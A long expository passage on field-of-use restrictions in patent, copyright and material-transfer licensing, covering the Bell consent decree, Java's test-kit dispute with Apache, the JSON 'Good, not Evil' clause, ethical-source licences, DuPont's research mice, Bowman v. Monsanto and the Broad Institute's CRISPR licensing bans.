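The 1956 settlement was a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides accept without a trial. It required Bell to license all its existing patents free to anyone who applied, except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had their own agreements. In return, licensees had to offer Bell licences to their own patents for a reasonable fee. Bell could charge reasonable royalties on later patents, and had to supply American licensees with manufacturing drawings and specifications at a reasonable price. The decree also barred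 AT&T from agreeing with others to divide fields of manufacture or sale, and from granting exclusive patent licences, according to the summary in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1981).

The decree opened the patents to every field but confined AT&T itself to the regulated telecommunications business. The limits of that business were hard to define. In the 1981 case, AT&T asked the court whether it could sell telephones and computer terminals through a separate subsidiary. Two smoke alarms that were identical apart from a wire could be treated differently under the decree. Judge Biunno observed that an alarm wired to the nearest fire station is a communications terminal, which AT&T could supply, while one that only sounds in the hallway might fall outside its permitted business.

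### Inventions after the decree

The decree made 7,820 patents free at once, about 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues used the decree to test whether Bell's patents had been holding back other inventors. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, so they counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of earlier citations. The main comparison covered 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others.

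Citations to the two groups moved together from 1949 to 1954. Citations to Bell's group then rose above the other group's, and over the first five years they were 17% higher than the comparison implied, or about 1,000 extra citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. The number of citations they made rose by 32%, against about 6% for large, old companies.

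The gap opened in 1955, a year before the decree, which would normally suggest another cause. Watzinger and colleagues point out that Bell had offered to license its patents in May 1954, so other companies could have expected the change. They also found that companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell's patents more often. Citations are an imperfect measure, since patent examiners add some of them and many useful products never lead to a patent.

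All of the increase came outside telecommunications, where 58% of Bell's patents had their main use. The journal version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting increase only outside that sector. A company could now copy Bell's telephone technology for free but had almost nobody to sell to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Bell's own factory and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

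The effect was larger and came earlier for the transistor patents. Using the same method on 72 of them, Nagler and colleagues found that citations rose by about 135% after the 1952 licensing programme began, with no further rise when royalties fell to zero in 1956. For the transistor, access to a licence on standard terms therefore seems to have mattered more than the price. Nagler and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of the licence from that of the training that came with it, or determine whether the later inventions would have appeared anyway, only more slowly. The transistor is also so unusual that a fair comparison is hard to find.

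Neither study measures the effect of a field limit alone, because the changes they track also involved price, access and, for the transistor, training. But both are relevant to a common defence of field limits, that the owner can find the right licensee for each use. Many who built on Bell's patents were small firms and newcomers in industries where Bell did no business. An owner dividing up fields in advance could easily have overlooked them.

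### Why steel and hammers come without use limits

Most goods never raise these legal questions because their sellers do not try to limit use. A steel mill does not ask whether a beam is for a school or a casino, and a hardware shop sells hammers without conditions. These sellers would often have the same motive to limit use as AT&T and its partners, since a mill would earn more if it could charge surgical instrument makers more than garden furniture makers for the same steel.

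However, the mill rarely knows who the final user is. It sells to merchants, who sell to workshops that have no contract with the mill, and any buyers who paid less could resell to those charged more.

Sellers also cannot see how buyers use a product after delivery. An electricity meter records how much power a household draws but not whether it ran an oven or a lathe, and a hammer's seller does not know what the owner hits with it. Even a specialised product can have unexpected uses. Judge Biunno remarked that an unconnected telephone handset can serve as a hammer, and the whole telephone as a paperweight.

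When buyers have alternatives, a seller who limits use may lose sales or have to lower the price, even if it could enforce the limit. A buyer who dislikes one mill's conditions can order the same grade of steel from another. The Motion Picture Patents Company could impose the conditions on its projector plates because exhibitors had no other projector to buy. Lexmark's customers could choose a cartridge without conditions, so the company had to cut the price by about a fifth to get them to accept the restricted one.

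A few everyday products have carried use limits. In a 1950 Supreme Court argument transcribed by Lone Dissent, a lawyer said that radio sets made under licence from the Hazeltine Corporation had to carry a notice that they were licensed only for homes, education and private non-commercial use. Today the patent owner could not sue a café owner who bought such a set from a licensed maker and played it for customers.

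Use limits last longer when the supplier still owns or controls what the customer uses. Car-hire firms commonly forbid racing and off-road driving because they still own the car, whereas a dealer selling the same model sets no such limits. Some Australian electricity companies sell cheaper power for water heaters through a separate circuit with its own meter, so the customer cannot easily use it for the oven. From 1911, AT&T's telephone tariff barred customers from attaching any equipment that the company had not supplied. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T thought the ban applied even to a plastic cover on the directory in a public phone booth. The company owned the telephones and the line, so exhaustion did not help its customers. Federal regulators began to dismantle the ban in 1968.

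The law mostly regulates the users of steel, tools, cars and power. Drivers need licences, builders have to follow building codes, and a person who attacks someone with a hammer can be prosecuted, but the shop that sold it can't. The police and inspectors who enforce these rules can enter places that a seller cannot. Governments, like sellers, sometimes have trouble seeing how people use ordinary goods. Britain taxes diesel for farm tractors less than diesel for road vehicles, and requires the cheaper fuel to be dyed red so that inspectors can spot it in a lorry's tank.

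## Software licences: Java, the JSON licence and the open-source rule

Software publishers have largely avoided the exhaustion rule by licensing their programs instead of selling them. American courts have often agreed with publishers that no sale took place, even when the customer paid once and could keep the disc for good, as a book buyer does.

### A licence in place of a sale

Timothy Vernor resold used copies of Autodesk's drawing program, AutoCAD, on eBay. Autodesk sent eBay notices alleging copyright infringement, and eBay removed the auctions, as Filewrapper's *Ninth Circuit* (2010) recounts. Vernor asked a federal court to declare his sales lawful under the first-sale doctrine, copyright's version of exhaustion, which lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it. He won in the district court but lost on appeal.

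The Ninth Circuit held that a customer is a licensee, not an owner, if the copyright holder specifies that it is granting a licence, significantly restricts the customer's ability to transfer the software, and imposes "notable use restrictions" (Fenwick, *Ninth Circuit Rules on Software Transfers*). Autodesk's agreement did all three and also reserved title to the copies. Autodesk's original customer had therefore never owned the copies and could not transfer ownership to Vernor.

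The ruling in *Vernor* (2010) also affects people who only want to run a program. Under the essential step defence, American copyright law allows the owner of a disc to make the temporary copy needed to run the program, but a licensee needs permission. Vernor's customers could not use the defence either.

The test is partly circular. A use restriction helps to show that there was no sale, and because there was no sale, the restriction survives. The digital-rights group EFF complained that a vendor could turn what looks like a sale into a licence by adding enough restrictions. The Supreme Court refused to let patent owners do something similar in 2017, although Lexmark had sold its toner cartridges, while Autodesk denied selling anything. By contrast, the EU's highest court ruled in *UsedSoft v. Oracle* in 2012 that a permanent software licence granted for a single fee counts as a sale.

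### When breaking a use term infringes copyright

Even a publisher that avoids exhaustion cannot enforce every term through copyright. Robert Jacobsen ran an open-source project that made software for controlling model railways. According to Stanford CIS (2008), Matthew Katzer copied and modified some of its files without describing his changes or including the licensing information, both of which the licence required. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract, partly because the licence was "intentionally broad".

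In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) the Federal Circuit disagreed. The licence allowed copying and modification "provided that" the user met its terms, so the court treated those terms as limits on the licence's scope. Brooks Pierce's *Federal Circuit Says "Open Source" Licenses Are Enforceable Under Copyright Law* explains that a copyright claim made an injunction easier to get and made legal fees and statutory damages available, the latter without proof of loss. This matters a great deal to people who give software away, because they lose no sales when a user breaches the contract.

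Jacobsen's terms concerned copying and modifying, which are exclusive rights of the copyright owner. Blizzard's ban on World of Warcraft bots did not concern an exclusive right, so in *MDY v. Blizzard* the Ninth Circuit treated it as only a promise, even though the court had just found under the *Vernor* test that the players were licensees. Mondaq's *Appeals Court World of Warcraft Bots Do Not Infringe* explains that a restriction on distributing copies can limit a licence's scope, but a ban on harassing other players cannot.

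A ban on using a program to plan air strikes looks more like the bot ban, however the publisher words it. A publisher has a stronger case against a company that copies the program into its own products for a forbidden market. Sun Microsystems, the creator of Java, tried to control such companies.

### Java on desktops but not in phones

Sun released Java, a programming language and the software to run its programs, in 1996. From 1998 it developed the specifications with other companies through the Java Community Process. Anyone could write an independent version of Java, but the version had to pass Sun's test kit before they could call it compatible or receive a licence to the patents that every version had to use. Sun could therefore make a limit on use a condition of access to the kit.

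The Apache Software Foundation, a charity that runs open-source projects, began writing its own version, called Harmony, in May 2005, and asked Sun for the kit in August 2006. Sun offered it free, but only if Apache accepted a field-of-use limit that would also bind Harmony's users. Apache's *FAQ* gives the example of a standard desktop computer running a tested copy of Harmony. Its owner could use it freely on a desk, but not inside a cabinet as a shopping-mall information kiosk or as part of an airport X-ray machine.

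In *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* (2007), Geir Magnusson, Apache's representative, gave Sun 30 days to offer better terms or explain itself publicly. He argued that the field-of-use limit broke the agreement Sun had signed as a member of the Java Community Process, which barred the company leading a specification from imposing contract terms that restricted anyone's right to create or distribute independent versions. Apache also pointed out that it had signed more than 15 other test licences with Sun, none with a field limit.

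In November 2010, Oracle, which had bought Sun that year, published the wording of its own field-of-use restriction. *Java SE 7 and 8 JSRs published* (2010), a Joda blog post by the Apache member Stephen Colebourne, quotes it. The clause permitted use on "General Purpose Desktop Computers and Servers" and excluded mobile phones, other wireless handheld devices, netbooks, kiosks, television set-top boxes, Blu-ray players, printers, storage systems, industrial controls, vehicle telematics and network switching equipment. Colebourne suspected, but could not prove, that Sun had offered Apache very similar terms.

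Those exclusions match the business in which Sun charged for Java. Sun gave away the desktop edition but charged for licences to a smaller one, Java ME, for phones. Jonathan Schwartz, Sun's former chief executive, testified in 2016 that the company had Java ME contracts with "all the major handset manufacturers", according to the trial record in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix Volume 2* (2020). A phone maker could also use Java ME free under an open-source licence, but it then had to share its changes. Most large makers were reluctant to do that, the Apache developer Stefano Mazzocchi told ABC News in *Google, Sun May Clash Over Android's Use of Java*. Harmony's licence required neither payment nor sharing, so a tested version that worked on phones would have let Sun's best customers stop paying.

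Apache said publicly that the limit protected parts of Sun's commercial business, and Riehle (2011) lists field limits among the tools that Sun and then Oracle used to hold back competitors. In eWeek's *JCP Gives Java 7, 8 Roadmaps Greenlight Under Protest*, a member of the committee that governed Java recalls being given a different reason for the refusal to license Apache, which was that nobody could enforce compatibility once code was available under a permissive open-source licence. That might justify stricter testing, but it does not explain the field limit, since a copy of Harmony that passes the tests on a desktop computer is just as compatible in a kiosk. The limit applied to rivals who had written their code from scratch, but as Wielaard (2010) notes in *Field of use*, the separate test licence for software derived from Sun's own open-source Java had no such limit.

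Apache's members discussed accepting Sun's limit. In an April 2008 email reproduced in the trial record, Mazzocchi proposed applying it to the ready-to-run version of Harmony but not to the source code, which would have let anyone build an unrestricted copy with a few commands. He wanted to show Sun that field limits were "toxic" to open development and easy to bypass. Other members objected to Apache giving its users legal warnings on Sun's behalf, and Mazzocchi recognised that Apache would for the first time be releasing software that was not open source.

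Most of the companies involved in Java sided with Apache but did little about it. Joda (2009) reports a straw poll in which members of Java's two executive committees backed Apache's view of field limits by 17 votes to 2, with 3 abstentions. Oracle had also publicly opposed such restrictions before it bought Sun. Silicon UK's *Apache Blasts Oracle As It Resigns From JCP* reports that the committee nevertheless approved the next two versions of Java in December 2010, by 12 votes to 3. IBM voted yes and said it was judging the technical merits, not the licence. The Apache Software Foundation resigned from the committee that month, concluding in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* that Java was proprietary technology available on whatever terms its owner chose.

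Oracle kept the limit but lost the market it protected. Google had built its own software for running Java programs on Android phones, using Harmony's code for some of the libraries. It avoided calling the result Java, so it never needed the test kit. Oracle sued Google over Android in 2010, and Apache shut Harmony down in 2011. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that Google's copying of Java's programming interface was fair use.

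Oracle's *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement* for the version of Java due in March 2027 still has nearly the same field limit, but it no longer lists netbooks. The test kit costs commercial licensees $100,000 a year and is free for non-profits, as it was in 2010.

### "For Good, not Evil"

The JSON licence had a vaguer restriction than Sun's field limit, which was precise enough for Apache to know what it was refusing. In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford published software for handling JSON, a format for exchanging data between web servers and browsers, under a standard permissive licence with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The condition applied to his code, not the format, so anyone could write their own JSON software without it.

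The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker writes in *Good and not Evil* (2019) that clients asked her for years what to do about the JSON licence's sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." The sentence does not define good or evil, or say who decides. A company can check whether its product is a printer, but not whether a court in ten years will call the product evil. Its lawyers also cannot tell whether the sentence limits the licence's scope or is only a promise. Douglas Crockford, who wrote the licence, has told audiences that IBM's lawyers asked him for an exemption, and that he gave the company, its customers, partners and "minions" permission to use his program for evil.

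The "Good, not Evil" sentence was a further problem for distributors of free operating systems, because they pass software on to people they never meet. Debian, a volunteer project that packages thousands of programs into one system, considered software with this term non-free. When a contributor asked Crockford to change it in 2010, he answered that anyone who could not tolerate the licence should not use the software. A reply in Debian's *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010) called the term's vagueness chilling, because people could not tell whether their own use infringed. In 2012 a Debian developer filed bug reports against every package containing the term, as Debian's *RFC on MBF* (2012) records. Izdebski (2019) confirmed that Fedora, another free operating system, does not allow the licence either.

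Trac, a project-management program, replaced its JSON code in less than two months, according to the blog Gramblings of a Gal. JSHint, a tool that checks programs for errors, had Crockford's code at its core and took far longer. Someone filed a complaint about its licence in 2013, and the problem was still keeping it out of Fedora in 2017. Its maintainers removed the last of the restricted code only in 2020. The main JSON library for Java dropped the sentence in 2022 and went into the public domain.

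None of this shows that the JSON licence's "Good, not Evil" clause prevented any evil. It burdened people who read licences carefully, and someone planning a crime was unlikely to be one of them.

### The rule against limiting fields

Debian's objection rested on a rule it had adopted in 1997. Bruce Perens, then the project's leader, drafted guidelines for deciding which programs Debian could include, and its developers revised them by email over about a month. In 1998 the new Open Source Initiative removed the references to Debian from the text and called it the Open Source Definition. Under its sixth clause, a licence may not stop anyone from using the program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The Free Software Foundation's own definition likewise begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

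The rule was a response to licences already in use. Some let universities and hobbyists use a program but not businesses, so nobody could safely include it on a disc for sale. Others had political aims. In a 1999 essay on the definition, Perens described a University of California licence that barred the South African police from using an electronic design program. He thought the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but after apartheid ended, people who had the program under the old licence still had to attach the ban to every modified version. A separate clause of the definition, which forbids discrimination against persons or groups, covers that case.

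Restrictions also accumulate when programmers combine code. If one in a hundred of an operating system's 2,000 programs had its own use limit, anyone installing the whole system would have to comply with 20 limits. A hospital might find that one author forbids animal research and another forbids work for the armed forces, and it would have to check the licences again whenever a program changed.

The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers much of the software in a typical free operating system, forbids anyone who passes on the code from adding restrictions. A programmer who merges GPL code with code barred from military use therefore cannot lawfully distribute the result. Apache had a related problem with Sun. The Apache licence lets recipients sublicense the code, so a promise to lift the field limit only for software under that licence would not have covered everyone who later received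 the code.

The problem would be smaller if every author used the same limit, since 20 copies of one rule are no harder to follow than one. But a standard text would still conflict with the GPL, and authors would have to agree on which uses to ban. Perens doubted that they should try, writing that a program must be equally usable by an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group, and that such arguments belong in Congress.

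### Ethical-source licences

In September 2019 protesters objected to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) using software from Chef, a company whose open-source tools configure servers. Seth Vargo, a former employee, withdrew code he had written that Chef's customers relied on. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License the same month. Its first version allowed the usual open-source freedoms but forbade using the software to knowingly endanger or harm people, and later versions tied the ban to international human-rights standards. The Open Source Initiative said the licence was not open source.

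Ehmke and other supporters of what they call ethical source argue that programmers share responsibility for harm they can foresee, and that a rule requiring them to serve every user is itself a moral choice. They answer Perens that leaving the matter to legislators helps little when the state is committing the abuse. A reference to human-rights law also gives a court more guidance than Crockford's "Evil", although treaties and declarations mostly address governments and leave much open to dispute.

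Enforcement is a harder problem. An agency that downloads a free program and runs it on its own servers never has to tell the author. Even if the author finds out, the forbidden use may not infringe copyright under *MDY*. Under federal law, a copyright owner can sue the US government only for compensation, and only in a special court, so an author could not get an injunction to make ICE stop.

The Chef dispute shows how little control developers have over code they have released. Vargo had published his code under an open-source licence, so Chef was able to restore it from existing copies. Chef announced within days that it would not renew its contract with ICE, but it was responding to public pressure, not to a licence.

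Few widely used programs have adopted the Hippocratic License, although similar terms are common in licences for AI models. Its third version, released in 2021, lets authors choose modules on subjects such as mass surveillance, the military and fossil fuels. The modules make the terms more specific, but two projects using the licence can now impose different limits, so combining their code is again a problem.

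Companies have been more willing to restrict ordinary software for commercial reasons. HashiCorp, which makes tools for managing cloud servers, changed its licence in 2023 to forbid uses that competed with its paid products. Redis, the maker of a popular database, did much the same in 2024 to stop cloud companies from selling its program as a service. Outside developers continued the last open-source versions as rival projects, called OpenTofu and Valkey. Redis began offering an open-source licence again in May 2025.

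## Biological materials: research mice, saved seed and CRISPR

Scientists who share cells, mice or DNA routinely accept limits on their use, which programmers who share code mostly reject. Material transfer agreements set these limits. They are contracts under which one laboratory supplies another for stated uses. In the early 1990s each American institution had its own version, and negotiating the differences delayed research and sometimes stopped it. Some suppliers wanted rights to whatever the recipient invented, or a veto over what it published.

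In March 1995 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, issued the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement*, a standard contract for universities and other non-profits. An institution signs it once, and its scientists then record each transfer in a short letter. Signatories can still negotiate separate terms for a material with unusual commercial value.

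### The uniform agreement, clause by clause

The third clause allows a recipient to use the material only for teaching and academic research. The recipient may not use it in people, whether in a clinical trial or for diagnosis, without the supplier's written consent. The material must stay in the named scientist's own laboratory, and sharing it with anyone outside, even a colleague in the same building, also requires written consent.

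Commercial use requires a separate licence, which the supplier has no duty to grant. Commercial purposes include any sale, licence or transfer to a for-profit organisation, contract research, making products for general sale, and screening compound libraries (testing large collections of chemicals in search of a drug). A university that screened a library with the material would breach the agreement even if it never sold anything. Company funding alone does not make academic research commercial.

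The agreement defines copies and altered versions most carefully. "Progeny" are unmodified descendants, such as virus from virus or cell from cell. "Unmodified derivatives" include proteins that the supplied DNA produces. The agreement treats both as the supplier's material, however many generations later. A "modification" is something new the recipient makes that contains the material, such as a supplied cell line with an extra gene inserted.

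| What the recipient has | Who owns it | Passing it on | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, its progeny and unmodified derivatives | Supplier | Only with the supplier's consent | Needs a licence from the supplier |
| Modifications | Recipient, except for the supplier's material inside them | To non-profits, for research and teaching | Needs the supplier's written consent |
| Anything else made by using the material | Recipient | Free | Free |

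The last row means that a laboratory may sell a dye it develops for studying the cells, as long as the dye contains nothing from them. NIH deliberately left out "reach-through" rights, which give a supplier a claim on products the recipient develops with the material.

Other clauses protect the recipient's research. The supplier may not delay publication, and it may charge only for preparing and sending the material. If the supplier ends the agreement without good cause, the recipient can ask for up to a year to finish its experiments. When the research is over, the recipient must stop using the material, but it may keep its modifications if it still follows the terms. If the material becomes available from a catalogue or public depository, the agreement ends and the recipient only has to follow the least restrictive terms offered there.

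NIH noted that an institution that had not signed might not be bound, so each transfer letter certifies that the recipient's institution has signed.

### Why suppliers want terms that cover the offspring

A buyer with a breeding pair of mice or a sack of soybeans can replace the original and then supply everyone else, whereas someone who refills a toner cartridge still has only one cartridge. If every soybean planted yields 40 and each harvest is replanted, one sack becomes 40 sacks after one harvest, 1,600 after two and 64,000 after three. A seller with no control over the offspring would soon be competing with its own customers, who would have no research costs to recover.

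Cutting off supply, the supplier's simplest sanction, is also less effective when the product can copy itself. Surrey NanoSystems' customers had to come back whenever they had a new part to coat, but a laboratory with a healthy colony of mice can breed more without returning to its supplier. That supplier has to rely on a contract that covers descendants or on a patent, which covers each new copy no matter who makes it.

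### DuPont's mice

In the 1980s a Harvard laboratory, partly funded by the chemical company DuPont, developed a way to insert genes that make mice prone to cancer. The result was the OncoMouse. DuPont's own scientists developed Cre-lox, a method for switching off a gene in one tissue or organ. DuPont controlled the patents on both.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) describes the licence that DuPont expected academic users to take. The licence required annual reports on the progress of experiments and limited informal exchanges of mice between scientists. A reach-through clause entitled DuPont to revenue from any commercial application developed with the mice.

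Very few institutions or researchers signed. Some scientists passed mice to one another against their universities' advice. In 1992 the director of the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit in Maine that breeds research mice, announced that it would distribute OncoMice without a DuPont licence. Cre-lox mice were harder to get. No open repository stocked them before 1998, and scientists who had made a Cre-lox mouse often expected co-authorship in return for sharing it. Making a new mouse took at least 18 months and could still infringe DuPont's patents.

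After years of complaints, NIH negotiated an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and another on OncoMice a year later. The Jackson Laboratory could then supply both under a one-page transfer agreement and an institution-wide licence, with no royalties or reach-through rights. Aghion (2016) notes in *Économie de la science* that these terms covered internal research at non-profit institutions. DuPont gave up the reports and revenue claims that had burdened academic research, but it kept a use limit because companies still needed its permission.

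Murray and colleagues used the two agreements as a natural experiment. A journal article first describes each engineered mouse, and scientists who later use the mouse normally cite that article. The sample contained 2,171 articles introducing mice, published from 1987 to 1998, including 28 on Cre-lox mice and 102 on OncoMice. The comparison group was 1,895 articles on knock-out mice, which have a gene deleted, and 146 on mice with natural mutations. The University of Utah held a patent on the knock-out method but never enforced it, so access to those mice did not change.

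The team counted all 432,083 citations to the articles up to 2006 and compared the trend for DuPont's mice with the trend for the others. If citations to a typical knock-out article fell by 10% over some period while citations to a similar OncoMouse article rose by 17%, the estimated effect would be 1.17 ÷ 0.90 = 1.30, an increase of 30%. The model also adjusts for each article's general popularity, its age and the calendar year, and sets aside the first two years because new research takes time to appear.

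| Citations to articles on DuPont's mice | Change relative to other mice |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| In the first three years counted | +22% |
| In later years | +43% |
| Cre-lox mice only | +47% |
| OncoMice only | +27% |
| From senior authors who had not cited the article before | +38% |
| From senior authors who had | +13% (could be chance) |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
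| Keywords already in use | −7.5% (could be chance) |

Most of the extra work came from newcomers, and much of it went in new directions. For Cre-lox mice, which had been hard to obtain, the increase came in basic research. Researchers had been able to obtain OncoMice, but anyone who moved towards a product was exposed to DuPont's claims, and the increase for these mice came in applied research.

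These estimates are uncertain. With only 28 Cre-lox articles, the standard error implies an effect for those mice of anywhere from about 17% to 84%. When the team allowed DuPont's mice a separate time trend, the overall effect started at about 15% and then grew by about 5% a year. Like the Bell studies, this one cannot isolate the effect of any one term, because paperwork, price and availability all changed at once. But newcomers accounted for most of the gain, as they did in those studies.

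Defenders of strict terms can reply that suppliers will invent less if they cannot charge for every use. In the published version of their study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. That is reassuring about academic scientists, who mostly make mice for their own research and for publication, but it is weaker evidence about companies that depend on sales.

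### Saved seed: *Bowman v. Monsanto*

The seed company Monsanto engineered and patented soybeans that survive its weedkiller Roundup, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. Growers of hybrid maize buy fresh seed every year because the offspring of hybrids yield less, but soybeans breed true, so farmers could replant part of their harvest instead of buying more seed. Monsanto therefore required growers to sign a licence that allowed one planting and barred them from replanting the harvest. They could use the harvest or sell it as a commodity, usually to a grain elevator, a business that stores and trades crops, according to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS rejects farmer's 'blame the bean' defense and patent exhaustion claim*.

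Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought licensed seed for his main crop each year. For a riskier late-season crop he wanted something cheaper, so he bought ordinary soybeans, intended for food or animal feed, from a grain elevator. Most farmers in the area grew Monsanto's beans, so he could expect many of these to carry the Roundup-resistance trait. He planted them, sprayed the field with Roundup, and saved seed from the survivors for the next season. WRVO (2013), a public radio station, reported that he raised eight crops this way.

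Monsanto sued. Bowman relied on the exhaustion rule, arguing that the patent no longer covered the beans because the farmers who supplied the elevator had Monsanto's permission to sell their harvest. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in May 2013. It held that exhaustion applied only to the particular beans he had bought, which he could eat, feed to animals or resell. By planting them he made new beans, and a sale does not transfer the right to make more of a patented product. Justice Kagan wrote, in a passage that SCOTUSblog quotes, that the patent would otherwise bring Monsanto "scant benefit", since other seed companies could soon reproduce the product and sell it to growers.

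Bowman also argued that soybeans sprout by themselves, so he had not made anything. Kagan called this the "blame-the-bean defense" and pointed out that he had not just passively watched the beans multiply. The Los Angeles Times' *Farmer loses seed patent case* quotes the Center for Food Safety, a critic of the large seed companies, as saying that the ruling "improperly attributes seeds' reproduction to farmers, rather than nature". That complaint is weak in Bowman's case, because he selected resistant plants by spraying them, but it would be much stronger for a farmer whose field had caught a neighbour's pollen. The Court left that situation open by declining to decide what happens when a product copies itself outside the owner's control. A month later an appeals court held Monsanto to its assurances that it would not sue growers over traces of its genes.

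The one-planting limit has a firmer basis than the single-use label on a toner cartridge, which the Supreme Court made unenforceable under patent law four years later. In *Contractual Expansion of the Scope of Patent Infringement through Field-of-Use Licensing*, Patterson (2007) had proposed that courts first ask whether the conduct would infringe the patent if no licence existed, because a licence should not be able to create new kinds of infringement. This test explains the difference, since repairing or reselling a purchased product does not infringe the patent but growing new copies of it does. By the same test, Monsanto could not use its patent to stop a buyer from feeding the beans to pigs.

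To enforce its patent, Monsanto also had to find the farmers who replanted. It sold seed to hundreds of thousands of growers, but a soybean field stays in one place, and a leaf sample shows whether the plants carry the trait. Monsanto took tips by telephone and hired private investigators. Bowman was easy to catch because he had written to the company to explain what he was doing. Monsanto tested eight of his fields, and a court ordered him to pay $84,456. By early 2013, the company had brought 142 patent suits against American farmers and small farm businesses, according to the Center for Food Safety. The restriction on replanting seed with the original trait ended when the patent expired in 2015. The University of Arkansas then released a Roundup-resistant soybean that farmers may replant.

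Monsanto's licences also restricted the products other seed companies could develop. DuPont had a licence to put the Roundup trait in its soybeans and wanted to add, or "stack", its own resistance trait. Monsanto maintained that the licence did not allow this. Prompted by the dispute, Schwartz (2011) asked in *Licensing Restrictions on Fields of Use vs. Adjacent Markets* why American law is relaxed about field limits but suspicious of patent owners who shut rivals out of neighbouring markets, when a ban on stacking could be described as either a field limit or a way of shutting rivals out.

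The economist Schwartz suggested comparing what everyone else loses with what the patent owner gains. If demand is a straight line and a patent owner charges a monopoly royalty instead of none, buyers lose $1.50 for every extra dollar of profit. He expected a worse ratio where the excluded firm would have made a different product or improved on the technology, because those benefits are lost too. A ban on stacking prevents such improvements. DuPont settled in 2013 and agreed to pay Monsanto at least $1.75 billion in licence fees.

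### CRISPR licences that ban harmful uses

The Broad Institute, a research centre founded by MIT and Harvard, has written limits into its licences to prevent harm, whereas DuPont and Monsanto were protecting income. The institute holds patents on CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point so that scientists can disable or rewrite a gene. In September 2016 it set out ethical terms for using the tool in farming, and it licensed the technology to Monsanto on those terms.

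Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, explains the three bans. He was then the institute's chief business officer.

- Licensees may not build gene drives, which spread a new gene rapidly through a whole wild species. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems.
- They may not create sterile seed, which would force farmers to buy again every year. Plants that are naturally sterile are exempt.
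- They may not modify tobacco, except for research that is not aimed at selling tobacco or to manufacture something else in the plant, such as a therapeutic protein.

Monsanto's licence barred farmers from replanting saved seed. Sterile seed would make replanting impossible, so the company would need neither a signed agreement nor investigators to prevent it. Researchers had proposed the idea decades earlier, but no company had brought it to market, and Monsanto had promised in 1999 not to. The Broad's restriction prevented Monsanto from using sterile seed to enforce its one-planting limit, but left it free to enforce that limit through patents and contracts.

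The same legal mechanism kept licensed amplifiers out of cinemas. A company that used CRISPR to make sterile seed would infringe the patent even if it had a licence.

The Broad's power to restrict uses comes with the patent, and nobody delegated it to the institute. The Broad consulted outside experts, then decided itself to restrict uses it considered harmful. The institute says in its *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* that it may prohibit uses that are "socially irresponsible based on current scientific knowledge and societal consensus". Rozen acknowledged that federal agencies already oversaw many of the same issues, but thought explicit terms in the licences were also important.

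Some commentators wanted other patent owners to copy the Broad. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted a group who urged innovators to use licences to restrict socially harmful applications but did not want licensing bans to replace policymaking. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies science policy at the University of Michigan, argued in *Nature* in 2018 that governments should use the patent system to regulate gene editing rather than leave the task to private owners. Her objection is about accountability. A company can usually appeal a regulator's decision, and voters can replace the politicians behind a law, but neither has much say in how a research institute interprets "societal consensus". The tobacco ban may be popular, but an owner with other values could use the same power to ban research on contraception.

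A patent is also an incomplete barrier, because it expires, applies only in countries that granted it, and can be avoided by using an older gene-editing method. In the most notorious misuse of CRISPR so far, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. The work involved no licence from the Broad, whose terms would have forbidden it. A Chinese court sent him to prison for practising medicine illegally.

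DuPont Pioneer, DuPont's seed business, controlled other CRISPR patents that growers needed, and in 2017 it and the Broad Institute began to offer a joint licence. The institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* confirms that the joint licence kept all three farming bans.

In its current general terms, online in March 2026, the Broad Institute says it does not license CRISPR for clinical use in human germline editing, meaning changes that a patient's descendants would inherit. According to its *Information about licensing CRISPR systems, including for clinical use*, companies can get non-exclusive licences for research and for selling laboratory tools. Licences for human treatments are exclusive at first, but another company can later apply to work on a gene that the main licensee is not pursuing. Those terms do not repeat the farming bans, which the institute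 lists among its licensing principles.

Universities and other non-profits need no written licence for internal research, and they may use the 1995 uniform agreement to pass on what they make. This leaves a gap in the gene-drive ban, which is a licence term and so seems to apply to companies. Much of the work on gene drives against malaria takes place in universities and non-profit projects, where the effective limits come from biosafety regulators and funders.

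### How often laboratories comply

Surveys suggest that academic scientists mostly ignore patents but cannot so easily ignore a supplier's refusal to send materials. John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed about 400 American biomedical researchers and reported in *Science* in 2005 that only 5% regularly checked whether a patent covered what they were using. Those whose universities had warned them about patents were hardly more likely to check. About 1% said that a patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of one. An appeals court had ruled in 2002 that universities had almost no general exemption for research, so a good deal of this work was probably infringing. Patent owners rarely sued, perhaps because a university laboratory is an awkward defendant and suing one would bring little in damages.

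Physical materials caused more trouble. In the same survey, 19% of the researchers' most recent requests for a material went unmet, and roughly one request in ten led to more than a month of negotiation over a transfer agreement.

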